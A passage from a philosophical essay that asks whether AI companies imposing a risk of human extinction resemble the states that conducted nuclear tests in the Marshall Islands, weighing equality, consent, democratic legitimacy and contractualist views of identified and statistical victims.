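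Some formal measures of social welfare support his view. Marc Fleurbaey, another economist, proposed one that gives a lower score to outcomes in which people fare unequally. As Rheinberger and Treich show, it ranks a coin toss that kills either both of two people or neither above one that always kills exactly one. Applied to all eight billion people, the same measure would rank a one-in-4,000 chance of extinction above the certain death of two million. A concern for equality can therefore count in favour of risking extinction.

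Most people would find that ranking hard to accept, and another of Rheinberger and Treich's examples suggests why. The American president and vice-president avoid travelling together so that one accident cannot kill them both. Wanting to spare each other bereavement is a good reason for a family to travel together, but a government has duties that somebody must survive to carry out. Extinction would end every project that depends on people, and a measure that only compares the living with the dead leaves out this loss.

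If extinction risk passes every test of equality and still seems wrong, the reason can't be unequal distribution. So the unfair burden, one of the five features that may have made nuclear testing wrong, doesn't carry over to AI. A critic can say that AI companies are endangering people as the testing states did, but not that they have singled anyone out to bear the risk of extinction. This leaves open whether the benefits are fairly shared, a question Keeney set aside by assuming that they were equal.

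Nuclear history suggests that imposing a risk can be wrong even when it falls equally on everyone. Sakharov objected to global fallout, which was spread far more evenly than Bravo's local fallout, because it would make people ill or kill them, whoever they were. Most of those people are not yet born, so the burden is unequal in another way, but his argument would have been just as good if they had all been his contemporaries.

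The scale of the disaster may well be what makes extinction risk wrong, but if so, nuclear testing is a poor precedent for it. Bravo exposed 67 people on Rongelap to a roughly 15% risk of fatal cancer, or about ten expected deaths. Those deaths would have been a grave wrong but not a catastrophe in Sunstein's sense. Standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't help much either, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum per life and ignores whether people die together. When the judge Richard Posner estimated the cost of extinction in the year 2100, he had to raise the value of each of 12 billion lives to $28 million to reflect the horror of it. The higher figure reflects a moral judgement about extinction but doesn't justify it.

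### Equality by exposing more people

Extending an unfair burden from a few people to everyone can make it equal without helping those who already bear it. Suppose the United States had responded to complaints about Bravo by dropping the same fallout on Washington. The officials and the islanders would have been equally exposed, but nobody on Rongelap would have been any healthier.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then bringing the fortunate down to the level of the unfortunate makes things better in one way, even though it helps nobody. But many people think a change that is good for no one can't be good in any way.

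In the sharing that Keeney described, the official takes on half the danger, so the islander's risk falls from 0.2 to 0.1. AI development doesn't lower anyone's risk in this way. Hubinger's forecast implies more than 800 million expected deaths worldwide, compared with about ten on Rongelap, and the only gain is that everyone faces the same risk.

Egalitarians can answer that equality is one value among several, so levelling down is better in one respect but much worse overall. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and they do not value equality in itself. Rheinberger and Treich set out an *ex ante* version of this view, which adds up everyone's prospects and gives more weight to gains for people whose prospects are poor. Making anyone's prospects worse lowers the sum, so levelling down never counts as a gain. Egalitarians and prioritarians can therefore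 agree that extending the islanders' risk to the whole world would make things worse.

So the companies can't excuse the risk by pointing out that everyone runs it. The levelling-down objection doesn't show that the risk is unfairly distributed, since everyone bears the same risk. But the islanders also complained that somebody had put their lives in serious danger, and that complaint never depended on a comparison with other people. It still applies here, because a person's objection to a one-in-ten chance of being killed is no weaker when her neighbours face the same chance.

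### Whether anyone may stake humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology called for a new kind of duty. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that earlier moral rules, such as "love thy neighbour", were about people alive at the same time as the person acting, and about effects that soon followed the act. Following these rules required no expert knowledge. Technology now has global, cumulative and irreversible effects, and people's power to cause them has outgrown their ability to predict them. Jonas concluded that the survival of the species had become a moral question, not just a matter of prudence for those now alive.

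He later turned this into a principle, which *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books quotes in English: the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action". This would explain how imposing a risk can be wrong even when everyone shares it equally, because the principle concerns what is at stake, not how the danger is divided.

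Jonas's principle gives little support to the precedent, however. Bravo never put the human species at risk, so if Jonas is right about why risking extinction is wrong, the people of Rongelap did not suffer that wrong. The fear that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere is a closer parallel to AI risk. Arthur Compton reportedly would have accepted a three-in-a-million chance of that happening, but Jonas's principle rules out even a risk that small.

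That strictness is also the best reason to reject the principle as it stands, because it would forbid gambles that make extinction less likely. Imagine an asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. A new kind of bomb would certainly destroy the asteroid, but has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. Using it would cut the risk of extinction twentyfold, from 2% to 0.1%. Taken literally, the principle would still forbid using the bomb, because that would make humanity's existence a stake in an action, whereas waiting for the asteroid would not.

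A defender of Jonas could say that the asteroid has already put humanity at stake, so the bomb only improves humanity's chances. This reading is sensible, but it replaces the ban with a rule against raising the total risk of extinction, and applying that rule requires estimating the risks of both acting and not acting. AI companies could then argue that their systems will prevent pandemics or wars that might otherwise kill everyone.

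Jonas had reason to distrust such estimates. If prediction lags behind technical power, people who want to go ahead can often find a figure that suits them. One section of his *The Imperative of Responsibility* is headed "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis", and an absolute ban at least leaves no room for picking a convenient estimate. This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the gamble, but it doesn't justify refusing a gamble that clearly makes everyone safer, as the bomb does.

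The weaker rule is still hard to satisfy if Hubinger's figure is right. AI that carries a 10% risk could lower the total risk only if humanity would otherwise face a more than 10% chance of extinction from other causes, and if AI reduced that chance by enough to outweigh the risk it added. This defence would be much easier to make if the risk from AI were one in a million.

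## Exclusion from the decision and risk shared by the decision-makers

People harmed by nuclear tests can complain of two wrongs. One is exclusion, where the government put them in danger without giving them any real say. The other is disregard, where the government chose them because it valued their lives less than other people's. A state could commit either wrong without the other. If it picked its test site by lot from all its districts and told nobody, it would exclude the people downwind without valuing their lives less. If it held a fair vote and the majority chose to test next to a minority it despised, the minority would have had a say but would still have suffered disregard.

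### The request to the people of Bikini

On 10 February 1946 Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor of the Marshall Islands, flew to Bikini Atoll and spoke to its people after church. According to Navy records, he asked whether they would "sacrifice your island for the welfare of all men". Their chief, Juda, answered that they would be pleased to go elsewhere if the tests would benefit mankind.

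The order of events counts against treating the Bikini islanders' apparent agreement to leave as consent. Navy planners had settled on Bikini as the most suitable site by December 1945, according to the National Security Archive. President Truman approved the test plan on 10 January, as the U.S. Naval Institute records, and later that month the Navy arranged for survey ships to go to the atoll. Atomic Archive's *Bikini Overture*, a chapter from the official account of the tests, mentions an "order to evacuate" and, in the next sentence, the islanders' "willingness" to leave.

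People can be willing to do what they are ordered to do, but their willingness amounts to consent only if a refusal would have made a difference. The Bikinians had little reason to think it would, having just seen the United States defeat Japan. They did get to choose where to go. Nine of the eleven family heads named Rongerik Atoll as their first choice, and a landing ship took everyone there on 7 March.

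Even if the Bikini islanders' agreement was genuine, it covered very little. They agreed to leave home for a programme of three explosions, and the United States went on to carry out 67 in the Marshall Islands. They also could not agree to anything on behalf of the people of Rongelap, who received the fallout from Castle Bravo eight years later.

### The petition of 1954

Seven weeks after the Bravo test, Marshallese leaders complained to the United Nations, which had placed the islands under American administration as a trust territory. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) is the copy of their complaint that American diplomats forwarded to Washington. A committee of the Marshallese Congress, which represented every municipality in the islands, wrote the petition. Eleven committee members and a hundred other islanders signed it, and the committee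 explained that collecting more signatures would require a three-month voyage around the atolls.

The petitioners were polite, calling the American administration "by far the most agreeable one in our memory". They described the burns, nausea and hair loss on Rongelap and Utrik, and their fear of losing more land, which they called "the very life of the people". They asked for the tests to stop immediately.

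They also proposed safeguards in case the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the eventual well-being of everyone in the world and could not take place elsewhere. They said the Americans should then move people and their valuables to safety before testing, teach the islanders how to protect themselves, set aside money for lost land and houses, and train Marshallese medical workers. The committee noted that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much danger if they had known not to drink the water after the dust settled.

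The Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised such territories, debated the petition that July. Gerig, a State Department official, recorded the votes in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*. The Soviet Union proposed ending the tests and lost by nine votes to one. India wanted the International Court of Justice to consider whether the tests were legal. The Council rejected the main paragraphs of India's draft by seven to two, and a shortened version by seven to three. It then adopted a resolution from Britain, France and Belgium by nine to three, with the United States voting in favour.

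The Australian Associated Press report *United Nations Approve U.S. Atom Experiments in Marshall Islands* described the resolution that passed as a recommendation that the tests continue. The resolution asked the United States to take the precautions the petitioners had requested and to deal promptly and sympathetically with claims for damage. *U.N. Approves U.S. Tests* (1954), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, said the tests were to continue if the United States considered them necessary for "world peace and security".

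The resolution granted much of the islanders' fallback request, at least on paper, but not their main one. They had accepted that necessity might justify the tests, but the resolution left the United States to judge what was necessary. No Marshallese had a vote. Britain, one of the resolution's sponsors, was already testing its own bombs on Aboriginal land.

In March 1956, with another series of tests approaching, the Marshallese Congress Hold-Over Committee repeated its demand in its *Re-iteration of the Marshallese People's Petition to the United Nations* (1956). American officials drafted a reply, the *Draft Statement on Nuclear Tests in US Trust Territory*, giving an assurance that President Eisenhower himself had made the decision and had found "no practicable alternative". The Council approved the tests again on 29 March, according to an *Item from the News Ticker* (1956). By then the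 Marshallese had twice put their case to the United Nations, and a spokesman had addressed the Council in New York, but they had no power to stop the tests.

### How officials chose the sites

The evidence of disregard is more mixed. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Report by the Director of Military Application*, written in late 1950, compared how many people lived up to 125 miles downwind of three possible sites for testing smaller bombs in the United States. The range near Las Vegas had the fewest and Dugway, in Utah, had by far the most, because of Salt Lake City. Nothing about this comparison is contemptuous, since an official who valued every life equally would also want to test where the fewest people lived.

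In a more troubling draft memorandum attached to the report, the Commission wrote that even with a site in Nevada, it would need Eniwetok in the Marshall Islands, Amchitka or somewhere similarly remote for tests whose hazards "may be beyond the limits acceptable in the United States". Amchitka is in Alaska, which was American territory, so the Commission may simply have meant that bigger explosions needed emptier places. However, the wording reads like an admission that islanders had to accept hazards that Americans did not.

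In 1953 it told Congress that it had wanted to test overseas until it was surer that explosions at home "would not endanger the public health and safety". Despite that doubt, it had tested in the Marshalls. A defender could again point to the small number of people on the atolls.

The number of people living near a test site can't explain a difference in dose limits, however, because a dose limit protects each person individually. ICAN and IPPNW Germany find that testing states often applied one radiation standard to local residents and another to the soldiers and scientists who ran the tests. A British report accepted fifteen times the recommended dose because only "primitive people" would be at risk. This is much better evidence of disregard than the locations of the test sites.

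Before testing in Algeria, French planners considered eight sites in France itself, according to ICAN and IPPNW Germany. They rejected six as unsuitable and one because it would have taken too long to study. They judged the eighth, in Corsica, politically risky, presumably because Corsicans could cause trouble for a government in Paris. France then exploded its first bomb in the Sahara while Algeria was fighting for independence. Planners can choose a site this way without believing that some lives are worth less, if they look for the people who can cause them the least political trouble. Exclusion from politics then helps to determine who is exposed to the fallout.

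Being able to vote did not guarantee a say in the decision either. The people downwind in Nevada and Utah were American citizens, but in the 1950 report the Atomic Energy Commission's officials planned to reassure the public rather than consult it. They intended to secure acceptance of the safety margins through "judicious handling of the public information program".

### Which wrong AI development repeats

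When the danger is extinction, AI companies can't confine the risk to people whose lives they disregard. An engineer in San Francisco who thought lives in Kiribati were worthless would still face the same risk as the people there.

Exclusion is much easier to find. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the then-imminent release of GPT-5. He remarks that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sought permission from "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives were at stake. Customers who accept the terms of service agree only to use a product. A catastrophe would also kill people who have never used a chatbot, and customers would be no safer if they cancelled their subscriptions.

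People outside the United States are more excluded from decisions about AI than Americans, who can at least elect the politicians who would write the rules. The leading AI companies are in the United States, which is why Häggström wants strict regulation to start there and binding international agreements to follow. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *AI eye-opener*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, called for internationally negotiated limits on the most dangerous capabilities. India could restrict the sale of AI within its borders, but that would do little to protect Indians from a system running in an American data centre. Their position is something like that of the Marshallese, who lived with the results of decisions by a government they could not vote out.

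Häggström also cites press reports of polling in the United States and Britain, and concludes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. If so, the companies are acting against the public's wishes as well as without its permission. But polls in two wealthy English-speaking countries are weak evidence of what the rest of the world wants, and respondents may not have thought much about the question. The complaint about exclusion doesn't depend on the polls. The United States would have wronged the people of Rongelap by not asking them even if most of them would have agreed.

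### The argument from shared risk

The people who build AI have a reply that Commodore Wyatt did not have. They will die too if they are wrong. As an argument against the precedent, it goes like this:

1. Nuclear testing was wrong because officials imposed on other people a risk that they did not bear themselves.
2. The developers of advanced AI bear the risk of extinction along with everyone else.
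3. Therefore AI development lacks what made nuclear testing wrong.

The second premise is true by definition, since extinction spares nobody. But the conclusion follows only if the officials' safety was the only thing wrong with testing, and the history of the tests suggests otherwise. On 1 May 1962 France set off a bomb called Beryl inside a mountain in the Algerian Sahara. A cloud of radioactive smoke escaped, and about 2,000 spectators fled, including two French ministers, so in this case senior politicians shared the danger. Nomads later took their herds into the contaminated area without knowing the risk, and the Algerian government did not finish fencing it off until 1999. The nomads had no less reason to complain because two ministers had also been in danger.

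Beryl is an imperfect example of decision-makers sharing the risk, because the ministers had chosen to attend and could go home afterwards. The scientists at Trinity could not have escaped if the air had caught fire, but they had better reason than anyone to believe it wouldn't. Häggström's essay opens with a clearer example.

### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström asks you to imagine being in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of you. Häggström expects you to refuse.

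He uses the story to show how reckless it is to risk so much for so little, but it also tests the argument from shared risk, because the driver would die with his passengers if the jump failed. If the driver accelerated without asking them, cleared the gap and landed safely, they would still have every right to be furious, and it would be a strange defence to say that he could have been killed too.

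The driver wronged his passengers because they never agreed to the jump. If he had been alone in the car, the jump would have been foolish but would have wronged no passengers. If he had been steering by remote control from a safe office, it would have been even worse than it was. A safe landing would not have given him permission retrospectively. The same applies to OpenAI's release of GPT-5 shortly after Häggström wrote, even though no catastrophe followed.

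Häggström says the AI case differs from the taxi in three ways: nobody knows the probability of disaster, the stakes are vastly greater, and the taxi driver at least asks the passengers. He thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. Whether the second does is debatable, because the possible benefits are greater too. Saving five minutes is trivial, as Häggström says, next to the good that an AI model might do. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, jumping the bridge might be reasonable. Even then, the driver should ask anyone in the car who is able to answer.

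AI companies have no contract with most of humanity, which if anything makes their case worse than that of the driver, whom the passengers hired. One might object that being hired gives the driver a special duty of care that the companies lack. But the passengers at least chose to get into the car, and the driver also may not gamble with the life of a pedestrian on the bridge, who has agreed to nothing.

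Häggström makes an exception for negligible risks. He wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, because crossing any street is far more dangerous. He puts the risk from AI in double-digit percentages, but accepts that others may dispute this.

### What shared exposure shows

The shared-risk argument is partly right, because a developer whose own children would die in the catastrophe isn't treating other people's children as expendable in the way the British report treated "primitive people". She also has a strong motive to be careful, which an official thousands of kilometres from the fallout lacked.

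A decision-maker's exposure to the risk is also some evidence that she is sincere, but how much depends on what she believes. Someone who puts the risk at zero gives up nothing by sharing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put it at 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview that Häggström cites, so his decision to continue suggests that he sincerely thinks the gamble is worth taking. It doesn't show that he is right, because people also take reckless risks with their own lives.

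A developer's willingness to carry on may not even show that she would accept the whole risk. Among the reasons Häggström suggests for the companies' behaviour are that they think someone else will build the technology anyway and that each believes it will do so more safely than its rivals. A developer who thinks this way believes that most of the danger would exist without her, and that she is adding little to it or even reducing it. Her willingness to carry on is then no guide to whether a 10% chance of extinction is acceptable, because she doesn't think stopping would avoid that chance.

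### Why the same risk is not the same gamble

Two people who face an equal chance of death can reasonably disagree about whether to accept it. Suppose a woman considers only her own prospects and values the rest of her life without advanced AI at 1. With AI, she has a probability *p* of dying, and if she survives, her life will be better by *g*. The gamble improves her prospects if (1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) > 1, or equivalently if *g* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

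For a 2% risk to be worth taking, success has to make a person's life about 2% better. At 10%, the improvement has to be a ninth, and at 25%, the top of Amodei's range, a third. An AI developer who expects wealth, fame and a cure for ageing might easily find the risk worth taking. A farmer who likes her life as it is and expects little from AI would not, even if she agreed with the developer about every probability.

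People probably won't agree on how risky AI is, and they also differ in how much risk they will tolerate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson argues that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own Faust parameter but says it is far below the present risk. Neither man is obviously irrational, and it is hard to see why either should have to accept the other's limit.

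The people who build AI are also an unusual sample, because those who find the risk intolerable tend not to apply for the job, or they resign, as Coxon did. Those who stay are therefore likely to be more hopeful, or more tolerant of danger, than people in general, and their willingness to run the risk is weak evidence of whether anyone else would be willing. Coxon's resignation also ended his part in the decision without reducing his exposure to the danger.

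Capping the risk of each decision wouldn't be enough either. Häggström points out that anyone who accepts a 2% risk from GPT-5 would presumably have to accept it again for GPT-6 and for every rival company's models. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below one half at the 35th release. As with the nuclear tests at Bikini, agreeing to the first few releases wouldn't mean agreeing to the whole series.

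### A veto for eight billion people

The United States could have asked the people of Rongelap and accepted their refusal. AI companies can't do the same with everybody alive, because somebody would almost certainly refuse. If each person had an independent 1% chance of refusing, a community of 70, about the size of Rongelap's, would agree unanimously about half the time. With eight billion people, even if each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about one in 3,000.

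Häggström concedes that informed consent, the rule that a doctor may not treat a competent patient without her agreement, is difficult to extend to large engineering projects. Among attempts to do so, the closest parallel he finds to advanced AI is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. He argues that if everyone had a veto over projects of that size, the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop.

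A majority vote is the obvious compromise, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A patient, by contrast, may refuse an operation even if everyone else on the ward votes for it. Hansson's point is partly about wording, but the wording matters because a company that won a referendum could say that the public had approved its plans, but not that each person had agreed to the risk.

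A universal veto also has the problem that stopping AI affects everyone too. If Aaronson is right that AI might save people from other dangers, someone with an incurable disease could object to a halt as strongly as a neighbour objects to carrying on, and they can't both have a veto. The neighbour could answer that exposing her to a new danger is different from failing to rescue the sick person from an old one. Many people would agree with her, but they would be judging which objection is better, and a veto was supposed to make that unnecessary.

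The problem of scale weakens the precedent less than it first appears to, because the Marshallese did not claim individual vetoes either. There were about 11,000 of them in 1954, too many to expect unanimity. A committee representing all the municipalities accepted that a real necessity might override their objection. The Marshallese lacked collective power over the decision, which much larger groups can have.

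### Democratic collective consent

Häggström proposes roughly this. He drops the requirement of individual informed consent but denies that companies may therefore go ahead without asking anyone. He says they need "democratically legitimate collective consent", which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood the subject. He wrote that none of this existed in August 2025. He adds that the companies would need such consent even if there were no danger of extinction, because they expect their technology to transform work and most other parts of life.

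Nuclear history suggests that his conditions are not excessive. The Nevada test site was in a democracy, but the officials who recommended it wrote their report in secret and planned to manage public opinion afterwards. AI companies would have no better permission from voters if nobody mentioned the risk during the election. An international council approved the Marshall Islands tests by nine votes to three, but the islanders had no vote on it. An agreement on AI among a few powerful governments could also exclude people exposed to the risk, however good its safety rules were.

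Häggström's proposal leaves two large gaps. First, there is no world election, so a vote that met his conditions in the United States would still bind billions of people who could not take part. Second, if 60% of humanity accepted a 10% risk of extinction in a perfect global vote, more than three billion people would still face it against their will, including children too young to vote. Democracies impose some risks on people who voted against them, such as pollution from a new road, but most also have rights that a majority can't vote away, and the right not to be killed for other people's benefit is a good candidate for one of them.

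So a vote might be necessary but not sufficient. It would give the losers a fair chance to prevent the risk before anyone took it, which the people of Rongelap never had. Whether that is enough would depend on the size of the risk and what the losers stood to gain. The difficulty of organising such a vote does not justify going ahead without one. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without her consent to save her life, but not to try out a new technique.

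## Known victims, statistical victims and a risk to every living person

The Marshallese petition of 1954 described burns and hair loss in particular people, whom a doctor could have examined. Nobody can identify the victims of global fallout, so nobody could write such a petition for them. Having identifiable victims was one of the five features that may have made nuclear testing wrong, so it matters whether the victims of an extinction would be more like the Marshallese or the victims of global fallout.

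In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between identified victims, who are particular people known to be in danger, and statistical victims, who are a predicted number of people whom nobody can yet pick out. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) recounts his example of a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Strangers would swamp the post office with coins for her. But if Massachusetts needed a sales tax to stop its hospitals deteriorating and a few more patients dying, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

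### Named, unknown and unsettled victims

Statistical victims can be hard to identify for two reasons. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) separates them with imaginary disasters from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A government can stop a plague in two ways. Under one, Bob Johnson, of Florida, will lose a leg. The other will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, and it has two versions. In one version, the government releases a dust that is fatal only to a Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is. In the other, a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball on a random Californian.

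As far as anyone can tell, each Californian runs a one-in-40-million risk either way. But the dust already has a particular victim, with a name and an address, whereas the wheel has no victim until it stops. That gives three degrees of identifiability:

- Named: people know who the victim is, as with the islanders on Rongelap after Bravo.
- Unknown: the victim is a particular person, but nobody knows which one, as with the dust.
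- Unsettled: nothing yet determines who the victim will be, as with the wheel.

Who will die from global fallout is mostly not yet settled. Chance determines which carbon-14 atoms decay in whose body, and most of the people they will harm have not been born. Even afterwards, nobody will be able to identify these victims, whereas everyone could see whom the roulette ball hit.

### What the experiments found

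Schelling mentions the girl's age, her hair colour and the coming Christmas, so donors might be responding to those details rather than to the fact that she is a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to remove such details. In a laboratory study, participants could compensate other people who lost money, and were more willing to do so when chance had already determined the losers than when it was about to. In a field study, people gave more to a charity when it had already selected the family they would help than when it was going to select one from the same list. Neither group learned anything personal about the family.

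Doctors may show a similar pattern. According to *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity*, research from 1990 found that physicians deciding about an individual patient were more likely to recommend an additional inexpensive test, or a visit instead of a phone call, than physicians setting a policy for patients in general.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that teaching people about the identifiable victim effect made them give less to identifiable victims but no more to statistical ones. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated that study and did not find the effect. Whether the victim was identifiable explained 0.0% of the variation in the results (the 95% confidence interval reached only 0.3%). This doesn't refute the 2003 experiments, which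 made a different comparison, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the psychology.

The effect may also be limited to single victims. Majumder, Tai and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024) that in 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found it only when there was one victim. If they were right, we can learn little from it about how people respond to a hundred islanders, let alone eight billion people.

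### The case for giving priority to known victims

Even a robust effect on donors would not show that identified people have a stronger claim to help. The philosopher Johann Frick argues that they often do. His view is a form of *ex ante* contractualism, which goes by each person's prospects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines:

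- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise protects them completely.
- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names doctors know.

About a thousand children die with either vaccine 2 or vaccine 3. Yet Frick would choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 over vaccine 3. He asks what we would choose for one child, Ann, if we cared only about her. Rüger scores a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 2 then gives Ann an expected score of 9.99, against 8 for vaccine 1. The scores are the same for every other child, so a doctor who chose vaccine 2 could tell each of them, including those who died, that she had done what was best for them. A doctor who chose vaccine 3 could not say this to the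 thousand children it was certain to fail.

The same reasoning favours saving a trapped miner, Jones, over making safety improvements that would cut the risk of death for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. The improvements would save two lives on average, but Jones faces certain death, and none of the others has a claim nearly as strong.

Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on contractualism. He suggests that an extra chance of survival, like an extra pair of shoes, usually matters more to someone who has little or none. Raising one miner's chance from zero to near certainty can then be worth more than giving a hundred safer miners one extra percentage point each.

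In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) uses *ex post* contractualism, which is based on outcomes, to defend a limited priority for identified people. Suppose you must either point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The chance of killing someone is the same, but Zameska thinks you should destroy the box.

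Contractualism requires us to justify our acts to actual people. If someone is in the box, either choice is tragic but justifiable, because both people have equally strong complaints. If the box is empty and you fire the gun, you have endangered a real person for nobody's sake. Destroying the box is therefore the only choice that is sure to be justifiable. On this argument, knowing a victim's name matters only because it guarantees that there is somebody to whom we owe a justification.

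Zameska considers a case in which the box may contain a hundred people. The argument still seems to favour destroying it, which risks a hundred lives to spare one person the same risk. Zameska replies that contractualism has trouble with numbers even when no risk is involved. That is true, but it gives people who don't already accept contractualism another reason not to accept it.

### The case against

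Critics of the *ex ante* view say that it makes a victim's claim depend on what other people happen to know. In an example from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, which Suikkanen discusses in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. You can remove it, but doing so will give you pneumonia. If you leave it, it is certain to injure one labourer, ten times as badly as pneumonia would harm you. But each labourer's risk is only 1%, so each has a complaint a tenth as strong as yours, and the *ex ante* view allows you to leave the mine there.

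In Rüger's own, harsher example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with a slight but permanent disfigurement that lowers their score from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her.

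Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. On the *ex ante* view, you should now let Zeta die, even though the only thing that has changed is what you can see.

Another difficulty arises when many people are at risk. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines that you can save either a Californian called Ted or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has a one-in-10,000 chance of being picked, so a simple *ex ante* view would save Ted and let 800 people die. Frick agrees that this goes too far. He accepts that other moral reasons, such as the loss of wellbeing, would outweigh Jones's claim if enough miners were at risk, perhaps a thousand instead of a hundred,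 with the safety improvements saving twenty lives on average.

The *ex post* view seems to require vaccine 1, because some child is practically certain to die from vaccine 2, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg. This result is also awkward, because it would leave a million children on crutches although each had a better prospect with vaccine 2. T. M. Scanlon, the founder of this kind of contractualism, originally held the *ex post* view but has since endorsed the *ex ante* one, as Suikkanen notes.

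Steuwer's position lies between the two. He counts an unknown victim's complaint in full, because under contractualism an act must be justifiable to a person, whether or not anyone knows who that person is. He would therefore let Bob Johnson lose his leg rather than release the dust. But he would permit the roulette wheel, because until it stops nobody faces more than a one-in-40-million risk.

That accounts for both Zeta, who is already in her box, and vaccine 2. It also makes morality depend on whether some events are truly random, which Rüger thinks is too much for a moral theory to assume. But Steuwer is right that not knowing who the victim will be does not weaken anybody's complaint.

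### Three ways to expect fifty deaths

We can see what the dispute means for extinction by comparing three risks that each cause fifty deaths on average. The first falls on 100 named islanders, the second on 2.5 billion people around the world, and the third on all eight billion people alive, who will either all die or all survive.

| Who is at risk | Each person's risk | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
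| 100 islanders, independently | 1 in 2 | 40 to 60 deaths |
| 2.5 billion people, independently | 1 in 50 million | 36 to 64 deaths |
| 8 billion people, together | 1 in 160 million | No deaths |

In each of the independent cases, the death toll has about a 96% chance of falling within the range shown, and somebody will almost certainly die. In the extinction case, the chance that anyone dies is 1 in 160 million.

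An *ex ante* contractualist thinks the risk to the islanders is by far the worst. Each islander has a complaint 25 million times as strong as that of anyone in the group of 2.5 billion. The extinction risk comes last, because each person's risk is less than a third of the risk to each member of that group.

*Ex post* contractualists rank the islanders and the 2.5 billion about equally, since around fifty people will end up dead in either case, each with a full complaint. They disagree about extinction, depending on how they treat probability:

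- If they ignore it altogether, extinction is the worst of the three, because the possible outcome contains eight billion deaths. But this approach would forbid almost everything, since nearly any act has some remote chance of killing someone.
- If they treat equal expected losses alike, all three cases tie.
- If they discount a complaint by the chance that nobody will suffer the harm, extinction comes last, as it does on the *ex ante* view.

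Steuwer uses a similar case to show that *ex post* contractualists can't combine the last two approaches. A gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians and will otherwise harm nobody. The expected number of deaths is one, as with the roulette wheel, but no Californian has more than a trivial complaint. He concludes that they must give up treating equal expected losses alike and allow the gas.

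With the gas, the *ex ante* and *ex post* complaints are also identical. Everyone in California shares the same fate, so Ann's prospects are the same as those of whoever turns out worst off.

### Why extinction has no unknown victims

If AI kills everyone, everyone alive at the time is a victim. Neither chance nor genetics determines who dies, so the only uncertainty is whether it happens.

This affects how strong each person's complaint is. When a hazard will kill a fixed number of people, exposing twice as many halves each person's risk, and with enough people exposed, each individual's complaint becomes trivial. But a 10% chance of extinction would still give each person a 10% chance of being killed if the world's population doubled. Each person can therefore object to the full risk, however many others share it.

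In the table, that probability was one in 160 million, so the complaint was negligible. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is at least a fifth of the risk to the imaginary islanders and hundreds of times the average person's risk of fatal cancer from global fallout. By this measure, a person facing a 10% risk of extinction has a complaint comparable to that of someone on Rongelap rather than someone in Paris or Chicago who breathed a trace of carbon-14.

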